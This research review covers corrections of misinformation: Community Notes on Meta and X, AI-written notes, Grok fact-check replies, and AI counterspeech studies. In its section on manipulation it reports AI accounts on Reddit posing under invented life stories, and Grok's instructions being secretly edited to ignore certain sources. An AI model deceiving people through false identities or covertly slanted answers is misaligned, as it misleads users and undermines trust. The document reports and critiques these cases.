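Corrections usually lower belief in a false claim without removing it completely, but one much-cited analysis seemed to show that they fail when the subject is science. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) pooled experiments with 60,861 people on false claims such as the one that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips. It concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. Its abstract gives an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, while its critics quote 0.11 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.26). Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

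Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this null result to combining two different measures. The first is how far belief falls after a correction, and the second is how much of the falsehood's influence remains, compared with people who never saw it. Chan and Albarracín gave the second a negative sign and averaged the two. Suppose a false story raises someone's belief from 30 to 60 and a correction lowers it to 45. The correction has removed 15 points and 15 remain, so the average of +15 and −15 is zero, even though the correction undid half of the story's effect.

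In *Reply to* (2025), Chan and Albarracín agree that zero means as much correction as leftover influence, and the two teams disagree more about what counts as a success than about the evidence. Chan and Albarracín defend the measure because, in their view, debunking a claim means showing people that it is false, not just reducing belief in it. Combining the two effects also let them include more experiments, since only 28% had measured both. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.50), clearly above zero. That figure may be somewhat high, because they also found signs that researchers leave unsuccessful corrections unpublished.

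The effects can also last. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published simultaneous experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still apparent more than two weeks later.

People in these experiments read the correction because researchers showed it to them. On a platform, someone has to notice the post and write a correction, and readers then have to come across it.

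### What replaced Meta's fact-checkers

In the United States, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads now write Community Notes on posts, replacing the outside fact-checkers that Meta dropped in 2025. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American election since the change (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

Meta says that after a year and a half Community Notes has more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. The figures also don't show how many misleading posts went without a note. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) provides a rough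 check, reporting that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Volunteers may have written notes on posts the website didn't cover, so 3% isn't the system's overall coverage. It does suggest that volunteers are not doing the same job as professional fact-checkers.

In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where they may replace fact-checkers too. Meta's oversight board warned that notes were not enough to replace fact-checkers and urged the company to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

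### How a Community Note reaches readers

Far more is known about Community Notes on X, because X publishes the notes, their ratings and the code that ranks the notes. A contributor who thinks a post needs context writes a short note, normally with a link to a source, and marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of appearing under the post.

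A simple average of the ratings would let the larger political camp win. X's software instead tries to explain every rating with a formula. In plain terms:

predicted rating = overall average + how generous the rater is + how helpful the note is + (the rater's viewpoint × the note's slant)

The software adjusts all these values until its predictions match people's ratings as closely as possible. It has no data on raters' politics, so it infers each rater's viewpoint from the notes that person has liked and disliked, and the resulting scale closely matches left and right, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Only the "how helpful the note is" term counts toward whether the note is displayed.

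Suppose the overall average rating is 0.5 and 100 people rate a note. Ninety lean left and call it helpful, while ten lean right and call it unhelpful. The note's simple average is 0.9, but its slant explains this pattern completely, so its helpfulness score stays near zero and X doesn't display it. If raters on both sides gave another note an average of 0.9, slant couldn't explain that, and its score would rise to about 0.4. The calculation also pulls every score toward zero, and it takes many ratings to outweigh this, so a good note with few ratings scores lower than it should.

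X displays a note once its score passes a threshold, but most notes never reach it. In October 2026, 88% of all notes had the status "Needs More Ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever appears. Some undisplayed notes lack raters. Others have dozens of ratings, most of them favorable, but from only one side of politics.

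Corrections of partisan claims often fail for that reason. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumors, describes one case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). During the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers presented screenshots of changing vote counts on the Associated Press website as proof that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. People and bots proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

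X's code also never displays a Community Note saying that a post is accurate, however highly people rate the note. The system therefore doesn't help readers who doubt a true post.

### What notes do to a post

People share a post less after a note appears on it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The second study also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that a user would delete their post. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X, so they have an interest in the program's success, but outside researchers did both studies. Those researchers could not randomly assign notes to posts, so their estimates depend on how well they matched posts with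 notes to posts without them.

The notes also seem to be accurate, at least on a subject that experts can check. In a separate study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

However, notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened, so their effect on its total engagement is much smaller than 46% or 62%.

### Notes written by AI

X began letting AI bots write Community Notes in 2025, partly to reduce this delay. Anyone can apply to run a bot, which must first submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% of these must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse, and an automated check screens for notes that offer opinion instead of addressing the post's claims. After that, the bot can propose notes but not approve them. People rate the notes, and the bot's daily quota grows if they rate them well.

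Li and Bakker ran their own bot from November 2025 to January 2026, using only posts that X users had already flagged as possibly misleading. For each post, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was justified. It rejected 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% for insufficient evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and automated checks removed any with broken links, too many words or an opinionated tone. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes the bot published with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

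X displayed 13.1% of the bot's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The comparison is unfair to the bot, because it could start only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came before the bot's. Later notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. The bot's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

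To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The bot's notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. The difference in how many notes would have appeared was too small to be reliable. When the same person had rated both a bot's note and a human's note on one post, the ratings tied in 71% of comparisons, and the bot's note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

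Raters could see that the notes came from an AI, so the high scores did not come from mistaking them for human notes. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100 than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. The averages therefore support Li and Bakker's description of the advantage as extending across the political spectrum, but only barely for right-leaning raters.

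When people explained their ratings, they praised the bot's sources more often and called its notes biased or argumentative less often. They liked how the bot wrote and what it cited, but they were about equally likely to call both kinds of note incorrect, so there is no sign that the bot's notes were more accurate. Among the complaints made more often about the bot, the most common was that its note wasn't needed, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

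The bot did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, which have plenty of published rebuttals. It had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Its pipeline had no specialized tool for detecting fakes, and a text search would find little about a newly made image. AI counterspeech may therefore be weakest against some of the material that AI has made easier to produce.

A broader comparison looks much more favorable to AI. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of 24 AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X displayed 18.0% of their notes and only 8.9% of human ones. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in which posts people and bots can annotate and which notes they can submit. People can write notes on any post, while bots work from a list of posts that users have already questioned. X also displayed 18.0% of the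 human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study. In R Street's data, 17.6% of the human notes said that a post was accurate, a kind of note that X never displays and bots cannot submit.

### Who runs the bots

AI's share of the notes shown to readers rose quickly. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people running the accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By October it was clear that X itself ran most of the productive bots. DiResta reports that six accounts using X's Community Writer wrote 55% of the notes shown in September.

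As Miller and colleagues describe it, this system looks for posts that users have questioned, including by asking Grok whether a claim is true. One model predicts which of these posts will end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, one of which X trained on what raters had previously found helpful, then research the post and write drafts. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or whose sources don't match the post's picture or video. After a note is submitted, another model checks the first few ratings and withdraws the note if it is doing badly, so that volunteers don't waste time on it.

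Over four weeks in June 2026, the system drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, submitted notes on about 40,000 and had notes displayed on about 3,600. Its notes received 22% of volunteers' ratings but made up 52% of the notes displayed. Since X admitted AI writers, the number of notes displayed each day has grown by 86%. Many of these notes add coverage, since 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human note at all, although some people may have held back because a bot had already written one. Another 30% had only human notes, so people still find misleading posts that the bots miss.

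Every stage of the system aims at notes that raters will approve. That usually favors neutral language and good sources, but it also discourages submitting corrections that one side will reject however well supported they are. AI writers still cover politics, and in R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of human ones. These rates don't show how many true corrections the models discarded as unlikely to win approval.

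The arrangement also gives X more control over the corrections. Twitter created Community Notes so that users, rather than the company, would decide what needed correcting. Volunteers still have the final say on each note, but X's models now choose many of the posts and write most of the text. DiResta points out that outsiders can't easily compete, because they have to pay for Grok and for access to posts, while X's engineers can use both for free.

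AI writers also depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers, citing Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact much more than human contributors do. When DiResta built a bot to correct election rumors, many official election websites blocked it, so it couldn't use their information until journalists or fact-checkers published it. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checks, the bots that replace them may have fewer sources to cite.

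### Asking a chatbot about a post

Someone who doubts a post on X can tag Grok in a reply instead of waiting for a Community Note, often with just "is this true?", and Grok posts a public answer. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 such exchanges from the feature's first three months, March to May 2025. People usually wanted information. General questions made up 36.6% of requests, and another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something. Attempts to win or provoke an argument made up 12.5%, and jokes 9.9%. About half of the requests were in English.

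In this sample, 76.8% of users made only one request to Grok. Those who came back used it more for debates and a little less for checking facts. Thomas Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. Grok's users were disproportionately Republican and Perplexity's were disproportionately Democratic. Grok may therefore reach some people who would ignore a traditional fact-checker.

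Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, compared Grok with Community Notes on the same posts. They sampled requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". After they removed deleted posts and replies, 29,294 posts remained that at least one person had questioned. By October, 84.4% of these had no Community Note, displayed or not, and only 3.3% had one on display.

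Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. Where a post did get a note, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7% of these posts had a note on display before anyone asked. Most of that delay probably came from waiting for raters to agree, which faster writing alone can't remove. On posts with any note, a contributor had usually written the first one within about half an hour of the first question, or even before it. R Street's data fit this, since AI and human notes both took about six hours to get a verdict.

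The 84.4% figure makes Community Notes look worse than it is. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% accurate, and under X's rules an accurate post should normally have no displayed note. Coverage was still very low among the posts Grok judged false, of which 25.7% had at least one proposed note and 7.0% had one on display. True coverage could be a little higher, because the study could not include deleted posts, and people sometimes delete a post after a note appears on it.

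Grok can also tell people that a post is true, which Community Notes can't. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them, although 60.6% of the ratings on those notes were favorable. Half of the posts that people questioned may have needed confirming.

Grok also looks slower when measured from the time of the post, because in 2025 people who wanted something verified typically asked about six hours after the post went up, when many others had already read it. Few people then saw the answer. Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes, whereas a note appears directly under the post for everyone who sees it from then on. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, but one note on a popular post could easily reach more people than all thirty.

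### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, an older version of Grok, agreed with a given fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, Grok's similar rate of agreement is not strong evidence that it was accurate. They may have disagreed because the posts were ambiguous or because the line between "uncertain" and the other verdicts was unclear.

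Wack and Warren used Perplexity to judge 600 cases independently. Where it reached a clear judgment, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures look better than the fact-checkers' because they exclude uncertain cases. They may also overstate Grok's accuracy, since two models that draw on the same websites can make the same mistakes.

Grok and Community Notes sometimes contradict each other. X displayed notes on 152 of the posts that Grok judged true, flagging them as misleading. Wack and Warren used an AI to classify the 171 notes, and 57.3% of them said that the post's central claim was false, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Another 37.4% accepted the central claim but objected to the framing, missing context or a detail, so Grok and the note could both be right. This second group includes posts that are accurate but misleading, for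 which a simple verdict of "true" works badly.

Readers can't easily settle such conflicts from Grok's answers alone, because only 30.4% of the answers in the sample named a source or gave a link. Nearly 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. By contrast, every AI-written note in R Street's data included at least one link.

### Approval before publication

Requiring opposing raters to agree on a Community Note makes it hard for one person, company or political camp to put a false correction under a post. A note can still be wrong, since both sides can share a mistake. The requirement also keeps most notes from appearing, including good ones on the subjects where people disagree most.

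Grok's answers don't need approval from a group of raters or anyone else, so a mistaken verdict can go straight to the person who asked. The company that trains Grok can also change how it answers every question. A wrong answer may reach only a few dozen people, including at least one who was unsure enough to ask.

Other users could write a Community Note on Grok's mistake, but contributors rarely write notes on replies, and Grok's answers are all replies. Wack and Warren found 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about, and only one had a displayed note.

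## When AI corrections are wrong, backfire or manipulate

In an early experiment on AI fact-checking, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who read its verdicts became no better at telling true news from false. Chatbots have since become fairly good at rejecting false stories that others have already investigated, but they still make serious mistakes about events from the past few hours. Even an accurate correction can annoy the person who receives it, and some ways of making corrections more persuasive are manipulative.

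### An early failure with true headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each one, a third could click to reveal the verdict, and a fourth read fact-checks by people.

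ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It did much worse on the true ones, confirming three, labeling four false and giving uncertain answers about 13. This version of ChatGPT could not search the web, so it could not confirm news that was missing from its training data.

The AI's mistakes affected what people believed. Belief in the four true headlines it labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it gave uncertain answers about rose by 9.12 points. Readers may have taken a phrase such as "It is possible that" as mild support. The increase is based on only two headlines, so something peculiar to them could have caused it.

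The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by making people more confident in the true ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it could hardly have had the same effect.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's verdicts were 29 points more likely than people who didn't look to believe headlines it had correctly called false. This may be because they clicked mainly on headlines they already found believable.

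ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its error rates don't indicate how often current models make mistakes. The experiment is still useful because, unlike many newer tests, it tested true claims as well as false ones.

### How current chatbots do

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots, all with web access, on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed the story was true. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected its premise.

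Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and they challenged them more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories in most cases.

In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers on average, ranging from 10% for Claude to almost 57% for Inflection's model, according to The Decoder. Chatbots have probably improved since then, but we can't tell by how much from the 2025 and 2026 tests because they used different stories. The 2026 test also left out some of the weakest performers from 2025, including Inflection and Perplexity, and that alone would have improved the average.

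NPR counted a muddled answer as a failure even if it contained a useful caution. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave helpful context and links. One of Meta AI's answers shows why the stricter scoring is reasonable. Asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It mentioned that it had found no official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped.

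A more important limitation is that all 15 stories in the test were false. A chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show whether current models still cast doubt on true news as ChatGPT 3.5 did.

A study by 22 public broadcasters looked at answers about the news more generally and found more problems. Journalists judged that 45% of the answers from four AI assistants had at least one significant fault, according to DW. The faults included poor sourcing, missing context and mistakes, and 20% of the answers contained major factual errors. NPR judged only the main point of each answer, so an assistant could correctly reject a false story while getting some of the details wrong.

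Good evidence seems to help AI fact-checking more than extra reasoning does. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their training scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure of accuracy across different verdicts, where 1 is perfect. Advanced reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, though unevenly. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce (NPR, 2026).

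Publishing a fact-check doesn't guarantee that AI models will answer correctly. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

### Breaking news and the killing of Charlie Kirk

Reliable sources are scarcest in the first hours after a major event. After a gunman killed Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025, Grok told some users that Kirk was alive and called an FBI reward offer a hoax. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person as the suspect before the authorities identified Tyler Robinson. Grok later acknowledged the mistake, but by then the innocent man's name and face were circulating on X.

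Other systems made similar mistakes. Perplexity's bot on X called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about Kirk's death was fabricated. For a time, Google's AI summary identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest.

Similar problems had occurred that May, during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan. People who asked chatbots to check rumors about the fighting often got more falsehoods in reply, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025).

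A model's training ends months before most people use it. Everything a model had learned about Kirk by September 2025 described a living man, so reports of his death conflicted with its training. Web search is supposed to fix this, but the first results mix early reports, guesses and jokes. A rumor repeated by many accounts can look like a story with many independent sources. Unlike a reporter, a chatbot can't call the sheriff to check and has to rely on what others have already published. The problem can last for days. In the debunking experiment that began six days after Kirk's death, the AI still denied in some conversations that anyone had killed him.

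A chatbot that tells neighbors an innocent man is a murderer does more harm than one that gives no answer. In the first hours after a killing, it would often do better to say that a claim is unconfirmed. But DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that vague uncertainty can make a false claim more believable, so "The police have not named a suspect" is safer than "It is possible that this man did it."

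### Tailored replies to hateful posts

Debunking conversations work partly because they answer a person's own reasons. But in an experiment on X, tailoring did not help when the aim was to make people behave better.

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 on 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive no reply, a generic reply that people had written in advance, or a reply that Llama 3 tailored to their post. Replies of both kinds either encouraged empathy for those under attack or warned that hateful posts could damage the poster's reputation. The researchers then tracked the users' posts for two weeks.

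The generic warning worked best. People who received it wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group, which averaged 9.07. Those who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic one, after adjustment for differences between users. A tailored appeal to empathy made people's language more toxic than a generic appeal did. It also made them 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post than people who got no reply.

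This is stronger evidence that the tailored replies failed than that they made matters worse. Deletions were the only outcome on which an AI reply did significantly more harm than no reply, and the generic appeal to empathy had nearly the same effect. The researchers made 18 main comparisons, so about one would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance, and the significant results were fairly close to the threshold.

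The experiment can't show that tailoring was to blame, either. An AI wrote the tailored replies and people wrote the generic ones, so the two differed in more than tailoring. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized the AI's writing and felt deceived. Testing generic replies written by Llama would help separate these explanations.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) appears to contradict these results. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues had versions of Llama 2 answer 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Nearly 4,800 people then rated a selection of the replies, including how likely each was to persuade the commenter to be more civil. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply judged replies more suitable and more persuasive than generic ones when the model had also seen the preceding messages and ten of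 the commenter's earlier posts.

However, "generic" means different things in the two studies. Cima and colleagues' generic replies were written in response to the toxic comment, so Bär and colleagues would have called them tailored. The newer study therefore tests whether adding the conversation and the person's history improves an AI reply that already addresses the comment, not whether such a reply is better than a fixed message.

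The studies also measured different outcomes. Cima and colleagues asked bystanders to guess how someone else would react, which they acknowledge is not evidence of actual persuasion. A paid survey participant may find a polite appeal reasonable even if the person who wrote the insult finds it patronizing. The X experiment is better evidence for predicting what happens on a platform, although it covers only one platform in one summer.

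The newer paper's title is also more optimistic than its results. The researchers built 36 versions of their system and had people rate seven. Four versions given further training on other conversations did worse than the generic baseline. One of these was given the same conversation and user history as the best version, but 91% of its replies contained no direct request or appeal for better behavior, and 9% were toxic. The extra training had taught it to sound like ordinary Reddit users, who often insult people.

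Counterspeech against hate can still work. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned four kinds of reply among the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages on Twitter. Asking senders to take a minority's perspective reduced hate speech. The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) concludes that success depends heavily on who replies, what strategy they use, who is attacked and what the researchers measure. None of these experiments weakens the evidence on conspiracy theories, because people in those studies had agreed to discuss a claim that facts could address, while an insult often contains no claim to correct.

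### Helping people write their own replies

AI could instead help people write replies that they post under their own names. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, from the German digital research institute bidt, suggests that such help may be most useful to people who are inexperienced or unsure what to say.

In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026), 550 Americans wrote replies to two posts skeptical of COVID-19 vaccines. One post misused statistics and the other told a personal story. Some participants wrote alone, and the rest used a version of Google's Gemini, either to improve a finished draft or for help from the start.

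People with AI help rated the effectiveness of their replies at about 6.0 to 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for those who wrote alone. But they thought the replies sounded less like them (about 5.8, compared with 6.3). The replies still mostly expressed their own thoughts. Only people who could ask the AI for anything while writing felt that their replies reflected their thoughts less well, perhaps because they could more easily let the AI supply the argument.

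Rewriting with AI made replies longer and added more factual claims. That could make them more persuasive, given how persuasive fact-heavy chatbots are, but only the people who wrote the replies rated them, and other readers may skip a paragraph that impressed its writer. With or without AI, people answered the personal story mainly with logic and statistics, which someone describing their own illness may find dismissive.

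AI help raised people's opinion of their replies but did not detectably change their willingness to post them. Li and colleagues emphasize that people who thought their replies were effective were more willing to post them, and propose that AI could encourage counterspeech in this way. But that link may exist because confident people both rate their writing highly and enjoy posting it. The researchers also excluded people who had access to the AI but never used it, which makes the groups a little less comparable.

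AI-assisted writing avoids some of the problems of automated replies, because a real person decides to speak and can take responsibility for what they post. But the AI can still make mistakes, and someone who asks for help because they know little about vaccine statistics is poorly placed to notice when it gets one wrong.

### When correction becomes manipulation

A correction can be accurate and still manipulate someone. A useful test is whether the method would still work, and the person would still accept it, if they knew how it worked. Evidence passes this test fairly well. *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI wanted to change their minds had little effect on how much their beliefs weakened. A false identity fails the test because it works only while the person doesn't know about it.

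Bär and colleagues' experiment was partly deceptive in this way. To make their accounts look like ordinary users, the researchers gave them common English names, shared posts from NASA and ESPN, and made small talk about sunsets. They posted the replies themselves and told people about the study afterwards, but recipients didn't know at the time that they were talking to researchers or that an AI had written half of the replies.

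From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. People award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and neither its moderators nor its members knew about the experiment until it was over. The moderators made it public in April 2025.

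The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments answered only the post. For personalized comments, a second model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their posting history. Imitation comments came from a model trained to imitate comments that had won deltas. According to the team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the generic comments won a delta 17% of the time, the personalized ones 18% and the imitations 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments.

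The AI accounts also used invented life stories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, and that some had discussed painful subjects with an invented person. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

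The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to keep out harmful material. They said asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. They admitted breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics committee had earlier advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

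The need for realism is a fair argument for hiding bots when studying some questions, such as whether a community would notice them. But experiments with consenting participants had already measured how well AI persuades, and they found large effects. The Zurich experiment also wasn't especially good at measuring persuasion, because it compared the bots with ordinary human comments, many of them probably written with little care. It didn't vary the bots' false life stories separately either, so it can't show how much they added.

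Profiling added one percentage point to the success rate, about as much as personalization added in the large British experiments. An honest corrector would therefore lose little by refusing to profile people. There is much better evidence for a different kind of tailoring, which is answering the reasons a person has offered. The system that Cima and colleagues tested falls between the two, because it reads someone's earlier posts to pick up their interests and style. Those posts are public, but most people don't write them expecting a machine to use them to tailor its approach.

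A corrector can also mislead people with true statements, for instance by listing the benefits of an mRNA vaccine but leaving out the rare risk of heart inflammation. A user who later learns about the side effect has good reason to distrust everything else the corrector said.

### Who controls the corrections

A chatbot's owner can change how it corrects people by editing a few lines of hidden instructions. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI, Grok's developer, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, and it promised to publish them from then on.

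Musk has also openly intervened in Grok's answers. The New York Times reported that in July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation among the biggest threats to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead. The newspaper also found that updates to Grok had moved its answers on many political questions to the right.

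The question about civilization has no correct answer, so the new answer was no more wrong than the old one. But Musk changed the old answer because he disliked it, and he could change an answer about election fraud the same way. Experts also warned journalists covering chatbot fact-checks during the India–Pakistan conflict that programmers can deliberately bias the answers (Dawn).

Governments can influence chatbots through law. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Governments can also influence foreign models by shaping what they learn from. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered more favorably about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese rather than English. The researchers attribute this to the state's control of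 Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. An American chatbot could therefore give a user in one of these countries a biased correction even if nobody at the company intended it.

### Proposed safeguards

Cima and colleagues recommend that anyone using such systems disclose the AI's involvement, have people review the replies, limit profiling, check for bias and manipulation, and let users contest the replies or opt out. Other proposals add links to sources and a requirement that replies be true. These measures address different failures, and several are less effective than they sound.

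Disclosure would have prevented the deception in Zurich. It should cover who runs the system and what its instructions are, because readers can't learn an owner's preferences from the label "AI-generated". Publishing the instructions would expose a change like the one in February 2025, but not a bias the model learned in training.

Links let readers check a correction, but only if the sources support it. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from their cited sources. The sources can also be unreliable. In NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

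Outside audits can find errors that a company has missed or does not want to publicize. But the company may fix only its responses to the tested questions, rather than the underlying system. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Auditors therefore need to keep writing new questions and repeat the tests after every major update. The questions should cover true claims and same-day events, and some should be in languages other than English.

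Grok's errors after Kirk's death were apparently not deliberate deception, so a truth constraint would have done little to prevent them. Human review or a delay would have helped more, although both reduce the speed that makes AI corrections attractive.

Consent is easiest to establish when people request the correction, by tagging Grok or opening a debunking chatbot. Unrequested replies are harder to justify. Bär and colleagues argue that users of X agree to receive public replies when they accept its terms of service. That agreement covers replies from strangers, but it hardly covers an experiment conducted through invented personas. The researchers did let participants withdraw after the study, and 15 did.

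## Reach, speed and combined use

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers could apply a truth constraint to every conversation and correct everyone the AI had misled. On real services, neither measure would reach everyone, because some models would lack the constraint and some people would never see the correction. A comparison should therefore consider how many people each measure would reach as well as how well it works.

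### A worked example

The results from Costello and colleagues make it possible to put both measures on one scale. A misleading conversation with GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points (call this b). Under a truth constraint, it raised belief by 4.55 points (k). A correction after an unconstrained conversation lowered belief by 15.4 points (d). Let a be the share of misleading conversations that the constraint covers, and c the share of people misled by the remaining conversations who then receive a correction. The average change in belief is:

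(1 − a)(b − cd) + ak

The first part covers unconstrained conversations, which raise belief by b before corrections undo some of the increase. The second part covers constrained conversations, which nobody corrects.

| Conversations constrained (a) | Misled people corrected (c) | Average rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.9 |
| 60% | None | 7.5 |
| None | 20% | 8.8 |
| 60% | 20% | 6.3 |
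| All | None | 4.55 |
| None | 48% | 4.5 |

Correcting one person removes 15.4 points, while constraining one conversation prevents only 7.35. Correcting about 48% of the people misled therefore does as much good as constraining every conversation. Using both measures helps more than using either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. The 60% constraint alone saves 4.4 points and the 20% correction rate alone saves 3.1, but together they save 5.6, because some corrections follow conversations that the constraint has already weakened.

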